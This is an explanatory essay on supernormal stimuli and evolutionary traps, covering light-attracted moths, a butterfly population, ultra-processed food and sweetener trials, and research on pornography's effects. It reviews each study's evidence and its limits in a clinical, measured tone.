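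Learning can also lead animals into a trap. Gannets, large fish-eating seabirds, learned to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which are easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. To escape the trap, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. An animal can learn well and still do badly because what it learns depends on what it finds rewarding.

Using several cues may offer some protection, since a change that makes one cue misleading may leave the others reliable. *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* suggests this for swallows, which judge nest sites by the landscape, spring food and the presence of other birds. But the swallows' worst choices came from relying on the other birds, so an extra cue can also mislead. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes a similar mistake in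 young reef fish, which settled on dead coral because adults were there.

### Escape by selection

Natural selection can stop a false cue from misleading a population if some individuals respond to it less, pass this difference on and leave more young. This takes time, and Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can die out if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

Moths may be evolving a weaker attraction to lamps, which can reduce their numbers. In a field experiment by van Grunsven, van Deijk and colleagues, reported in *Experimental light at night has a negative long-term impact on macro-moth populations*, lighting had no effect on moth numbers for two years, but for the next three there were fewer moths at lit sites than at dark ones. In an earlier study, Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected caterpillars of the spindle ermine, a small moth, from five brightly lit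 urban areas and six dark rural ones. They raised all the caterpillars in the same conditions and released the adults in a large cage with a lamp at the far end. The urban moths' tendency to fly to the lamp was 30 per cent weaker than that of the rural moths.

Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured the same moths. Urban males had wings about 4 per cent smaller in area than those of rural males, and urban females had slightly narrower wings than rural females. Females with smaller wings were less likely to reach the lamp, and the same trend was weaker in males.

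So the urban moths may be just as attracted to light as the rural ones but less inclined or able to fly to it. If so, selection has reduced the harm without correcting the drive, but the moths may now travel less between patches of habitat. The researchers did not measure the moths' eyes, so a change in vision remains possible. They also could not rule out effects of the mothers' condition or of the caterpillars' first days in the wild. Doing so would require raising a second generation in the laboratory.

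According to *Trapped by habitat choice*, a trap can be very stable if the preference for a habitat is genetic. It is less stable if animals come to prefer the kind of place where they grew up, because a few will end up in the better habitat by accident and their young will then choose it.

### A butterfly that evolved into a trap

Selection can also create a trap. At Schneider's Meadow in Nevada, Edith's checkerspot butterflies originally laid their eggs mostly on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that withers early, so the caterpillars often starve. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain that stayed green longer. Caterpillars survived better on it from the start, so selection favoured females that laid on it. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, report that about 7 per cent of females preferred the plantain in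 1982 and about half by 1990. By 2005 every female they tested preferred it.

The owner died that year, and the new owners stopped grazing cattle. Grass then surrounded and shaded 96 per cent of the plantains. Egg-laying sites on exposed plants had been about 13°C warmer than the air, but those on plants surrounded by grass were only 6°C warmer. These butterflies need warmth, and by 2008 they had disappeared. Singer and Parmesan infer that the cooling killed them, partly because other heat-loving butterflies have died out in the same way. They had warned in 1993 that the population could come to depend on a practice that people might stop.

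The population would probably have survived if its females had varied in where they laid, with some still using *Collinsia*, which grew mostly in drier ground where the grass did not smother it. But an earlier population that used only *Collinsia* might also have died out, because the survivors of a severe frost in 1988 were confined to an area without any.

In 2013 and 2014 the butterflies returned, and a thorough search found nine webs of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. The nearest known population was almost 38 kilometres away, much further than these butterflies usually travel. The meadow recovered, but butterflies that had never evolved the preference had almost certainly replaced the original population.

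### Removing the false cue

People can sometimes end a trap much faster than natural selection can. Robertson and Blumstein report that the beer company redesigned its bottle without the bumps, and male beetles then went back to mating with females. If the redesign caused this, it is stronger evidence that the bumps mattered than the original observations were.

This kind of repair depends on knowing which cue misleads the animal. Solar panels polarise light as water does, so aquatic insects lay eggs on them. Adding a grid of white lines that do not polarise light stops the panels from attracting the insects. Someone who thought the insects were drawn to warmth or shine might never have tried this. Near beaches, councils can shade lamps, point them downwards or switch to longer wavelengths, which attract fewer turtle hatchlings.

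Where removing a misleading cue is impractical, people can make the better habitat more attractive. Street lamps on bridges draw mayflies up from the river, and the females then lay their eggs on the road. Lamps at the base of the bridge keep the mayflies near the water, where their eggs can hatch.

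## Sugar and ultra-processed food

Food companies try to make food that people will want, whereas street lamps attract mayflies by accident. They can add sweetness without calories, pack more calories into each mouthful, or mix fat and starch in any proportion. Human appetite evolved around wild foods, which offered a much narrower range of combinations.

### How the body detects energy

Humans are born liking sweetness. Newborn babies suck eagerly at sugar before they can have learned what it does. Sugar binds to a receptor in the taste buds. Cats lack a working version of this receptor and are indifferent to sugar, as one might expect of animals whose ancestors ate almost nothing but meat.

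The intestine also detects sugar. Mice without sweet taste receptors still develop a strong preference for sugar, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*. Artificial sweeteners activate the receptors on the tongue but not the circuit from gut to brain, and do not create the same preference.

*Learning of food preferences* describes the route of these signals. Glucose binds to a sensor on certain cells in the gut lining, which then excite nearby fibres of the vagus nerve. The fibres carry the signals to the brainstem, which relays them to dopamine circuits involved in reward. Fatty acids start a similar process at different receptors.

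Animals use the signals to learn which flavours go with energy. If an experimenter pumps sugar into a rat's stomach whenever it drinks cherry-flavoured water, and plain water whenever it drinks grape-flavoured water, the rat comes to prefer cherry, although the sugar never touches its tongue.

Sweetness therefore gets an animal to try a food, and the animal then learns from gut signals whether the food was worth eating. This learning should give some protection against sweetness without sugar, which never produces the gut signals, but many people drink diet cola for decades. The inborn liking for sweetness apparently persists with little reinforcement from the gut, and most of the other sweet things these people eat do contain energy.

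### When sweetness and calories do not match

In 2017 Maria Veldhuizen, Dana Small and their colleagues made drinks in which they varied sweetness with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, and calories with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that has almost no taste. A drink whose calories matched its sweetness could raise metabolism more than a drink with more calories, and people could also come to like its flavour more.

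Small's laboratory published a follow-up in 2020, in which 45 adults each had seven drinks over two weeks. Drinks containing both sucralose and maltodextrin made people's bodies less sensitive to insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood. Drinks with sucralose alone or with sugar did not. Each group had only about 15 people, so this result is suggestive at best.

Diet drinks replace sugar with sweeteners, but people may later eat the calories they missed. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues tested this in a 2012 trial with 641 Dutch children, who had one small drink a day for 18 months. Half got a drink with about 104 calories of sugar, and the other half got one with sweeteners that tasted much the same. Neither the children nor the researchers knew who was drinking which. The children on sugar gained 7.4 kilograms on average and those on sweeteners gained 6.4, so the sweetener group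 did not fully make up for the missing calories.

A European trial called SWEET, published in 2025, had a similar result in 341 adults who had recently lost weight. After a year, those who replaced sugary products with ones made with sugar substitutes had kept off 1.6 kilograms more than those who simply cut down on sugar.

The World Health Organization advised against using non-sugar sweeteners for weight control in 2023. Its review found that people who used them in trials weighed about 0.7 kilograms less, but that long-term observational studies linked them to higher weight and type 2 diabetes. People who are already gaining weight often switch to diet drinks, which could explain this link, and the WHO made its advice conditional partly for this reason. The trials seem the better guide to weight, though few lasted long enough to provide much evidence about diabetes.

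Sweeteners may still leave people hungry. In 2025 a team led by Kathleen Page at the University of Southern California gave 75 adults sucralose, sugar and plain water on different days. Sucralose increased blood flow in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite. People felt hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but not significantly hungrier than after water. This suggests that sweeteners mostly fail to satisfy hunger, with less evidence that they create it.

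### Fat and carbohydrate together

Few wild foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate. Meat and nuts are mostly fat and protein, while fruit and roots are mostly carbohydrate. A doughnut, by contrast, might contain 11 grams of fat and 17 grams of carbohydrate.

DiFeliceantonio and her colleagues (2018) tested how people value this mixture in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*. Participants in a brain scanner bid money for snacks shown in photographs. They offered more for snacks with both fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with mainly one of them, even though the snacks had the same calories and were equally familiar and liked. Reward areas of the brain also responded more strongly to the mixture.

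People were good at estimating the energy in fatty foods and poor at estimating it in the others. Small, the senior author, suggests in Medical Xpress' *Foods combining fats and carbohydrates more rewarding* (2018) that the brain overestimates the energy in foods that combine fat and carbohydrate because the two send separate signals. Rats show a similar effect. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, well-fed rats ate as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as they did of potato chips, but ate less of either one alone.

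The human result has only partly held up. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues repeated the auction with 60 Americans (*Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, 2021). The 30 with a healthy weight bid more for the mixture than for carbohydrate, but not significantly more than for fat. Among the 30 who were overweight or obese, the type of snack made no significant difference to bids. If the effect were a major cause of obesity, we would expect to see it in this group too.

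One possible explanation is that the diet itself weakens signals from the gut. *In defense of pleasure* describes an experiment in which people of healthy weight ate a snack every day for eight weeks. Those whose snack was high in fat and sugar came to like a low-fat food less, although they gained no more weight than people who ate a low-fat, low-sugar snack with the same calories. If this explanation is right, what people eat can change a drive they were born with.

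The mixture of fat and sugar is also not entirely new to humans. Breast milk supplies about half its energy as fat and most of the rest as sugar, so every infant used to grow up on this mixture. Adults probably ate it much less often before farming.

### Hall's trial in a hospital ward

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people overeat. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products, such as crisps, fizzy drinks and most packaged bread, made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived for four weeks in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order.

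The researchers served twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals served on the two diets contained nearly the same calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

This is a large effect for a diet trial, but it may not last. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, while intake on the unprocessed diet barely changed. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed about three weeks after the experiment ended. Participants also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and on those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets.

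Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, UPDATE, described in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*. They delivered food to 55 overweight or obese adults in England, who ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet at home for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed diet. Cravings for savoury food also fell more on the minimally processed diet.

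People lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, probably because their usual diet was worse. Before the trial, about two-thirds of their calories came from ultra-processed food, and few of them followed the official dietary advice. So choosing better ultra-processed food seems to help, though avoiding it seems to help somewhat more. But LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet than on the minimally processed one.

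### Energy density and eating speed

Hall's two diets were less alike than the matching suggests. The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre in the drinks. The drinks also brought the average calories per gram down to the level of the unprocessed meals, but drinks do little to fill people up, and the solid food had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the solid food in the unprocessed meals.

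In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the records of each meal from an earlier trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. They found that people on the unprocessed diet ate 57 per cent more food by weight but 330 fewer calories a day. If people had eaten the same weight of food on both diets, they would have got about 80 per cent more calories from the ultra-processed one. They actually got 15 per cent more, so their appetites corrected for most of the difference in calorie density, but not all of it.

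Brunstrom and colleagues also measured how evenly a food's energy was split between carbohydrate and fat. If x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two, their index is 1 − |2x − 1|. Olive oil and table sugar both score 0, and a food with equal energy from carbohydrate and fat scores 1. At lunch and dinner, the ultra-processed items people ate averaged about 0.65 and the unprocessed items about 0.42. The gap was smaller for whole meals, at 0.82 and 0.73, because people combined fatty items with starchy ones. Meals with a more even split tended to contain more calories, which fits the auction results.

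Another proposal is that people on the unprocessed diet filled up on fruit and vegetables because they were seeking vitamins and minerals. This is harder to believe, because they ate 99 per cent of the blueberries but only 25 per cent of the side salad. They seem more likely to have been eating what they liked.

Texture also affects how much people eat. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and people who eat fast tend to eat more before they feel full. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* by giving 41 adults two diets for two weeks each. About 95 per cent of the energy in both diets came from ultra-processed food, but one had textures that people eat quickly and the other had textures that take more chewing. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet, though they liked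 the meals equally.

That is almost three-quarters of the gap Hall found, with no change in the amount of processing. The comparison is rough, since the slow diet also had less fat and more protein. The participants' weight also did not differ between the two diets. However, an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, found that people did not compensate later for eating less.

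In *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, Hall (2024) presented early results from a trial that tries to separate the causes. The trial compares four diets, each for a week. The diets vary in energy density and in their share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine fat with sugar or salt, or carbohydrate with salt, above set levels.

| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Energy from hyperpalatable foods |
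|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable | 1.95 | 74% |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 1.90 | 56% |
| Ultra-processed, neither | 1.01 | 55% |

The first 18 participants ate about 1,000 calories a day more on the energy-dense, hyperpalatable diet than on the minimally processed one. When the researchers changed those two qualities, people ate less, even though over 80 per cent of their calories still came from ultra-processed food. Hall told a conference that "you can almost normalize" intake this way, according to This Is Tucson. These interim results cover only half the planned participants, but they suggest that processing matters mainly through the qualities it gives food.

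### Is it a supernormal stimulus?

*Burgers, brains, and evolution* describes modern food as "gustatory super-stimuli", and several popular books make the same claim. The claim is weak for sweetness alone. Cola contains about 11 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, while grapes contain about 16 grams per 100 grams and honey about 80, so people with access to beehives have always been able to taste something sweeter than a soft drink. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, but companies use correspondingly less of it.

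The claim works better for combinations of fat and carbohydrate. Few natural foods are as rich in both as a doughnut, and in an auction people will pay more for such foods than for others they like equally. But Hall's participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. In UPDATE, people preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed diet but rated the two diets about the same overall. If these foods are supernormal stimuli like the gull chick's red stick, it is strange that people do not report enjoying them much more. The auction suggests that people can want a food more without liking it more, but the trials did not measure wanting very well.

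Energy density and eating speed explain the trials better, and neither requires a stronger attraction to the food. They probably act on the mechanism that makes people stop eating. Fullness depends on cues such as the volume of food in the stomach and the time spent chewing, which used to correspond to the number of calories eaten. Dense, soft food provides the calories with only weak cues, so this misfire is the reverse of substitution. Siblings who grow up apart similarly lack the cue of a shared childhood, though they are related.

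The food was free on both diets in the trials, so price cannot explain the gap there, though it may explain much of what happens outside them. The ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of ultra-processed meals cost Hall and colleagues about $106 a week, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. Packaged food also keeps for months and needs little cooking.

According to *Neuroimaging and modulation in obesity and diabetes research*, the neuroscientist Alain Dagher has proposed that overeating is an adaptive response to cheap food. An animal that eats more when food is easy to get builds reserves for when it is scarce. On this view, people can overeat without food cues being any stronger than before. The food provides real energy, which people store, but the shortage that would have made those stores useful never comes.

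These explanations can all apply to the same food, and no trial has measured how much each contributes. There is good evidence that some modern foods lead people to eat more than they need, but much weaker evidence that they do so by being irresistible.

### The dispute over "ultra-processed"

The category of ultra-processed food comes from Nova, a classification devised by the Brazilian epidemiologist Carlos Monteiro and his colleagues. It sorts foods by how and why companies process them, not by their nutrients. Critics object that it puts factory-made wholemeal bread in the same group as sweets. Still, its definitions are clear enough that two people who independently classified the foods for Forde's trial disagreed about only 2 per cent of the lunch foods and 9 per cent of the dinner foods.

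In November 2025 *The Lancet* published three papers by Monteiro and 42 other researchers, who argued that ultra-processed food is displacing traditional diets and causing chronic disease. They reviewed 104 long-term studies, 92 of which linked such food to a higher risk of at least one disease. They called for warning labels, limits on marketing and other restrictions. Almost all of this evidence is observational, and people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food also differ in income, smoking and much else. The researchers accepted that there were few long trials but thought governments should not wait for more.

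Danish, Dutch and British researchers re-analysed the trials and came to a different view, which Ball (2026) describes in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* They found at best weak evidence that processing itself causes weight gain, because the diets also differed in texture, density and fibre. People may also have eaten less of the unprocessed food because they were not used to it.

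A trial that matches those features could settle the question, and one recent experiment provides part of the evidence. Dolan (2026) reports in *Even when calories and nutrients match* that adults had a larger surge of insulin after an ultra-processed meal than after a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. This suggests that processing can have effects that a nutrition label would not show, but a surge of insulin after one meal does not establish that people would gain weight.

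The category "ultra-processed" may be good enough for public advice, since most of the food it covers is energy-dense, soft and cheap. It is less useful for finding out which cue leads people to overeat. If a company had to reduce processing, it might keep the same energy density and texture, and people would probably go on overeating.

### How companies search for recipes

Food companies can find recipes that sell without a theory of appetite. The American market researcher Howard Moskowitz made the search for them systematic. People usually like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a peak that he called the bliss point, and then like it less. A company can estimate this peak by asking people to rate a few versions and fitting a curve to the ratings.

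Suppose tasters give a drink 40 points out of 100 when it has 6 grams of sugar, 70 points at 10 grams and 60 points at 14 grams. A parabola through these three results peaks at 11 grams, with a predicted score of about 71, which is higher than any of the tested drinks scored. With several ingredients the curve becomes a surface, but the method is the same. The journalist Michael Moss describes how Moskowitz used this method in 2004 to develop a new flavour of Dr Pepper, with 61 formulas and 3,904 tastings.

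This resembles the search that produced images to excite monkeys' neurons, except that the company tests real people at every stage. It also stops at the amount of sugar people like most, because more puts them off. A company that wants a stronger response has to change other features, such as fat, salt, crunch or how fast a snack melts in the mouth.

Ratings are a proxy for sales and can mislead. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its main drink with a sweeter recipe that had come out ahead in about 200,000 taste tests. Customers were furious, and the company brought back the old recipe within three months. People had been attached to the brand, and a recipe they prefer after one sip may be too sweet for a whole can.

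Sales are a more reliable test, because shops stop selling products that people don't buy again. Much like natural selection, this can favour food that people overeat over the years, even if nobody intends it. Some plaintiffs think that companies do intend it. *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks* (Ong, 2026) describes one of them, Bryce Martinez, a young man from Pennsylvania who developed type 2 diabetes at 16. He sued 11 companies and accused them of deliberately engineering addictive products for children.

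### Sugar taxes and appetite drugs

Governments can make the stimulus more expensive. Mexico introduced a tax of one peso per litre on sugary drinks in 2014, and purchases that year were about 6 per cent lower than expected without the tax. A 2024 study of five American cities with larger taxes found that prices rose by 33 per cent and purchases fell by the same percentage.

Britain designed its soft drinks tax to make manufacturers change their recipes. Since 2018, they have paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, one rate on drinks above that threshold, and a higher rate on the most sugary drinks. The share of drinks above the threshold fell from about 49 per cent to 15 per cent by early 2019. A year after the tax began, households were buying as much soft drink as before, but it contained about 10 per cent less sugar.

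The British tax worked largely by prompting many manufacturers to replace sugar with sweeteners. The drinks still taste sweet and still trigger the drive for sweetness, but the drive does less harm. The tax's effect on weight is less certain. A 2023 study of English schoolchildren linked it to an 8 per cent relative fall in obesity among girls aged 10 and 11, but found no such fall among boys or younger children.

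Drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, reduce appetite. They imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that helps people feel full. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but one injection of semaglutide works for a week. In a 2021 trial with 1,961 adults, people on the drug lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks and people on a placebo lost 2.4 per cent. When researchers compared semaglutide directly with tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, in 2025, people lost 13.7 per cent on semaglutide and 20.2 per cent on tirzepatide.

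These effects are many times larger than the difference between the diets in UPDATE. Such injections may also be lowering obesity rates across whole populations. Gallup found that by 2025 about 12 per cent of American adults had used them to lose weight, and the obesity rate had fallen from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent. The survey relied on self-reported height and weight, and it cannot show that the drugs caused the fall.

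The drugs also seem to change what people want to eat. In a small trial in 2017, people on semaglutide ate 24 per cent fewer calories when they could eat freely, and fatty, energy-dense food appealed to them less. But the drugs suppress the drive only while people take them. When participants in the 2021 trial stopped, they regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

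## Pornography

Pornography supplies the sights and sounds of sex without a partner, so it looks like a clear case of substitution. *Sexual Well-Being of Young People in Times of Widespread Pornography Use* (De Win, Van Hal et al., 2026) defines pornography as material that the user finds sexually explicit or arousing and that someone created to have this effect.

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli* that pornography is a supernormal stimulus. She holds that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved on the savannah and have not had time to adapt to modern technology. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes her point that other animals meet supernormal stimuli mainly in experiments, but "We humans can produce our own". Daniel Akst, who reviewed the book for *The Wall Street Journal*, objected that Barrett did not weigh the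 benefits of such stimuli against their harms.

Experiments firmly support the claim that pornographic images arouse people even when no partner is present. They do not firmly support the claims that these images arouse people more than real encounters do, or that they displace sex with partners or reduce the number of children people have. The evidence for those two claims is much weaker than the evidence that some modern foods make people overeat. People who discuss pornography as a supernormal stimulus often fail to distinguish the three claims.

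### Arousal without a partner

In a 2018 experiment, *Sexual Arousal and Implicit and Explicit Determinants of Condom Use Intentions*, men watched an erotic film clip and a neutral one. The test results imply that the erotic clip raised their reported arousal by about 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect, and their penile circumference by about 0.45 standard deviations. In *Bidirectional relationship between sexual arousal and (sex-related) disgust*, men and women also reported far more arousal after erotic videos than after neutral ones.

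The viewers knew they were looking at a screen but became aroused anyway. Sexual desire responds to the image much as the liking for sweetness responds to sucralose, regardless of what the person believes about it.

Arousal without a partner is much older than pornography. People can also arouse themselves by fantasizing, and other primates masturbate. Matilda Brindle and colleagues concluded in 2023 that masturbation has a long evolutionary history in primates. They also concluded that it may have functions of its own, such as flushing out infections after sex, in which case solitary arousal is not always a misfire.

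### Comparing pornography with a partner

A 2016 review, *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions*, gives three reasons to call internet pornography supernormal: videos are more arousing than other kinds of pornography or fantasy, new material is more arousing than familiar material, and people are more aroused by material they choose themselves. These may all be true, but they compare pornography only with other pornography or with fantasy. A supernormal stimulus has to produce a stronger response than the natural one, which here is a willing partner.

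*An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* makes the stronger claim that pornography tends to offer better sexual stimuli than people are likely to encounter in real life. The most direct comparison suggests the opposite. In *Porn or Partner Arousal*, Lawless and Karantzas (2024) asked 309 people in relationships matching questions about how much their partner and pornography had aroused them over the past month. On a scale from 1 to 7, partners averaged 4.93 and pornography 3.88, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

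This comparison is probably somewhat biased towards partners. Everyone in the sample had a partner, but 17 per cent had not used pornography in the past month, and some questions asked how often people felt aroused as well as how strongly. But the researchers recruited people through Reddit, including its forums about pornography, so the sample also included many enthusiasts.

Hormones offer a less direct comparison. Prolactin rises after orgasm and seems to reduce arousal. *The post-orgasmic prolactin increase following intercourse is greater than following masturbation* (2006) pooled three laboratory studies of men and women and found that prolactin rose 400 per cent more after intercourse than after masturbation. The researchers took this to mean that intercourse is more satisfying. If they are right, masturbation is a little like a diet drink, which lacks the later signal from the gut.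 In *Endocrinological, biophysical, and biochemical parameters of semen collected via masturbation* (1993), 38 infertile men each gave six semen samples by masturbation and six during intercourse. The samples from intercourse had more sperm, and the sperm moved better. But both results concern masturbation in general, and neither measures how strongly pornography attracts people beforehand.

People might often choose pornography even if they find partners more exciting, because it is cheap, available at any hour, and doesn't require persuading anyone. As with packaged food, convenience could explain much of its use without any exaggerated cue.

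### Exaggerated bodies

Artists have long exaggerated the features that people find attractive. Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the paintings. Art students did the same when they drew themselves from memory instead of from a mirror.

Slobodan Marković and Tara Bulut found a similar bias in preferences for bodies. They showed 456 people computer-generated female figures with different waist, buttock and breast sizes, and asked them to pick the most attractive and the most average. The figure people chose as most attractive generally had a narrower waist and larger buttocks and breasts than the one they chose as most average. This fits peak shift but does not establish a supernormal response, because a figure can be curvier than average and still be well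 within the range of real women.

Breast size is the usual example of an exaggerated cue, but when Jan Havlíček and colleagues surveyed men in Brazil, Cameroon, the Czech Republic and Namibia, most preferred medium breasts, with large ones second. The men consistently preferred firmer breasts. Doyle and Pazhoohi found that people rated augmented breasts as more attractive than natural ones regardless of size. This may be because firmness signals youth and surgery can exaggerate it.

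Popular pornography does not consist mainly of extreme bodies. Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, selected 19 actresses whose videos had over 41 million views on one site. The actresses' average body mass index was 18.6, compared with 19.9 and 18.7 for two sets of ordinary models in the same experiment. Sculley and Watkins also cite research showing that male users are particularly drawn to amateur material. If exaggerated bodies were the main attraction, amateurs should be less popular.

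### Novelty and habituation

Novelty is a better candidate. In many species, a male that has mated with one female until he loses interest will start again if a new female appears. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect. A ram can continue with at least 12 different ewes, and in one experiment the rams were still mating when the researchers got tired of moving sheep and stopped.

The loss of interest comes at least partly from habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus declines for reasons other than tiredness or dulled senses. O'Donohue and Geer (1985), in *The Habituation of Sexual Arousal*, tested for habituation in 40 men. Some men saw one erotic slide repeatedly, and others saw five slides in rotation. Each slide appeared for a minute, followed by a minute's break, up to 27 times. The men wore a gauge around the penis and rated their arousal after every slide.

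Arousal fell faster in the men who saw only one slide. Tiredness should have affected everyone, so it could not explain the difference. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5.5 per cent of the variation in penile response and 4.2 per cent in reported arousal. More explicit slides aroused the men more at first but did not prevent boredom, and reported arousal then fell further.

Arousal that declines with repetition can recover when the stimulus changes. In *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response during habituation* (2000), men became less aroused and less absorbed as they rewatched the same film clip, and both responses recovered when the clip changed. Women also habituate, though perhaps less. In *Habituation of female sexual arousal to slides and film* (1995), 42 women watched erotic film excerpts, and their genital response declined only slightly and was still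 considerable after 21 showings.

One study compared young men's responses to new scenes and to a new actress. Twenty-one men masturbated to films on seven occasions over about two weeks. The first six films showed different scenes with the same actress, and the men's semen and time to ejaculation did not change significantly. When the seventh film showed a new actress, they ejaculated faster and produced more semen with more moving sperm. These differences were barely significant in one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction, and none would have been significant in the usual two-tailed tests.

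Novelty generally restores a falling response, though in a small experiment described in *Habituation of Female Sexual Arousal*, new material raised eight women's physical arousal well above its starting level. Neither effect shows that pornography produces a stronger response than a real partner does. The unnatural feature of internet pornography is probably its pace of novelty. No ancestor could have met a new, apparently willing partner every few minutes, so there was no selection pressure to limit the response to such a sequence.

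Variety does not keep people interested indefinitely. In *Pornography*, a 1971 experiment, 23 young men spent 90 minutes a day for three weeks with a large collection of films and texts. They responded less and less, and were still bored by pornography eight weeks later. The internet offers far more than any 1971 collection, so the result may not apply there.

In a 2012 TEDx talk with more than 14 million views, Gary Wilson claimed that endless novelty could make pornography addictive and dull men's interest in their partners. Sculley and Watkins tested part of this idea with 123 heterosexual men. Each man rated photographs of five women, watched a one-minute slideshow of actresses, and then rated the same women again along with five new ones. The actresses were clothed, nude or having sex, depending on the group.

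| Slideshow | Familiar women | New women |
|---|---|---|
| Clothed | 4.17 | 3.88 |
| Nude | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| Having sex | 4.04 | 3.91 |

Pornography narrowed the gap in ratings between familiar and new women, but the men never preferred the new ones. Ratings of the familiar women's faces hardly changed, and ratings of their bodies fell by an average of 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with no clear difference between pornographic and clothed slideshows. The "familiar" women were strangers whom the men had seen once, so the experiment is weak evidence about wives and girlfriends.

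### Effects on partnered sex

Pornography would count as a severe trap only if it reduced survival or reproduction, but researchers have mostly studied whether it harms relationships.

An influential 1989 experiment by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues seemed to find that men who looked at centrefolds rated their partners as less attractive, and reported loving them less, than men who looked at abstract art. The effects were 0.91 and 0.69 standard deviations. According to PsyPost (2017), Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues suspected that the small sample had inflated these figures. They repeated the experiment three times with larger samples and found no drop in attraction or love.

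Studies that follow people over time are more worrying. Lawless and Karantzas questioned 249 of their participants again after two months. Those who had found pornography more arousing at the start showed slightly larger declines in sexual satisfaction, relationship quality and relationship stability. The correlation between initial arousal and later sexual satisfaction was −0.18, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the variation. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer found a larger difference among married Americans. Those who began using pornography between two surveys had an 11 per cent chance of divorcing by the next one, compared with 6 per cent for others.

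A study of this kind can show which came first, but not whether one caused the other. Someone whose marriage is already failing may start watching pornography and later divorce because of the earlier problems. The results also differ by sex. According to *Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner*, a 2025 diary study of couples, earlier research mostly links men's solitary use with less intimacy and women's with more. This difference is hard to explain if pornography simply draws people away from their partners, although men and women may use it differently.

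If pornography displaces sex, it should also reduce how often people have sex. Jean Twenge and colleagues analysed surveys of 26,620 American adults and found that adults had sex about nine fewer times a year in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s. Pornography did not account for the decline, which was larger among people who did not watch it. The surveys ended in 2014, and because they track whole populations, they cannot rule out displacement in some individuals.

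Comparisons between individuals are hard to interpret because causation could run in either direction. Healio's *Masturbation frequency may correlate with sexual dysfunction for men trying to conceive* (2024) reports that men at fertility tests who masturbated frequently tended to have less intercourse. *Pornography use, demographic and sexual health characteristics among university students* surveyed 450 Iranian students and found that pornography users reported more sexual desire than non-users and less satisfaction with how often they had sex. Perhaps pornography replaced some of the sex, or perhaps people who want more sex than they are having turn to pornography and masturbation.

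Many people use pornography while in a relationship. A 2026 British survey, *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses*, included 372 young pornography users with partners. Since Britain began requiring age checks in July 2025, about 31 per cent of them had watched alone and in secret at least weekly, and 75 per cent had never watched with their partner. The survey included only people who used pornography, so it does not show how common these habits are among couples in general.

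Doctors and sex therapists report seeing more young patients who blame pornography for sexual problems. Repeated viewing can weaken the response to pornography itself. In *Changes in erectile response to repeated audiovisual sexual stimulation*, men had less rigid erections on the third day of watching an erotic film than on the first. There is much less evidence that this effect carries over to sex with partners. Joshua Grubbs and Mateusz Gola followed men for a year and found no clear sign that watching pornography led to erectile problems.

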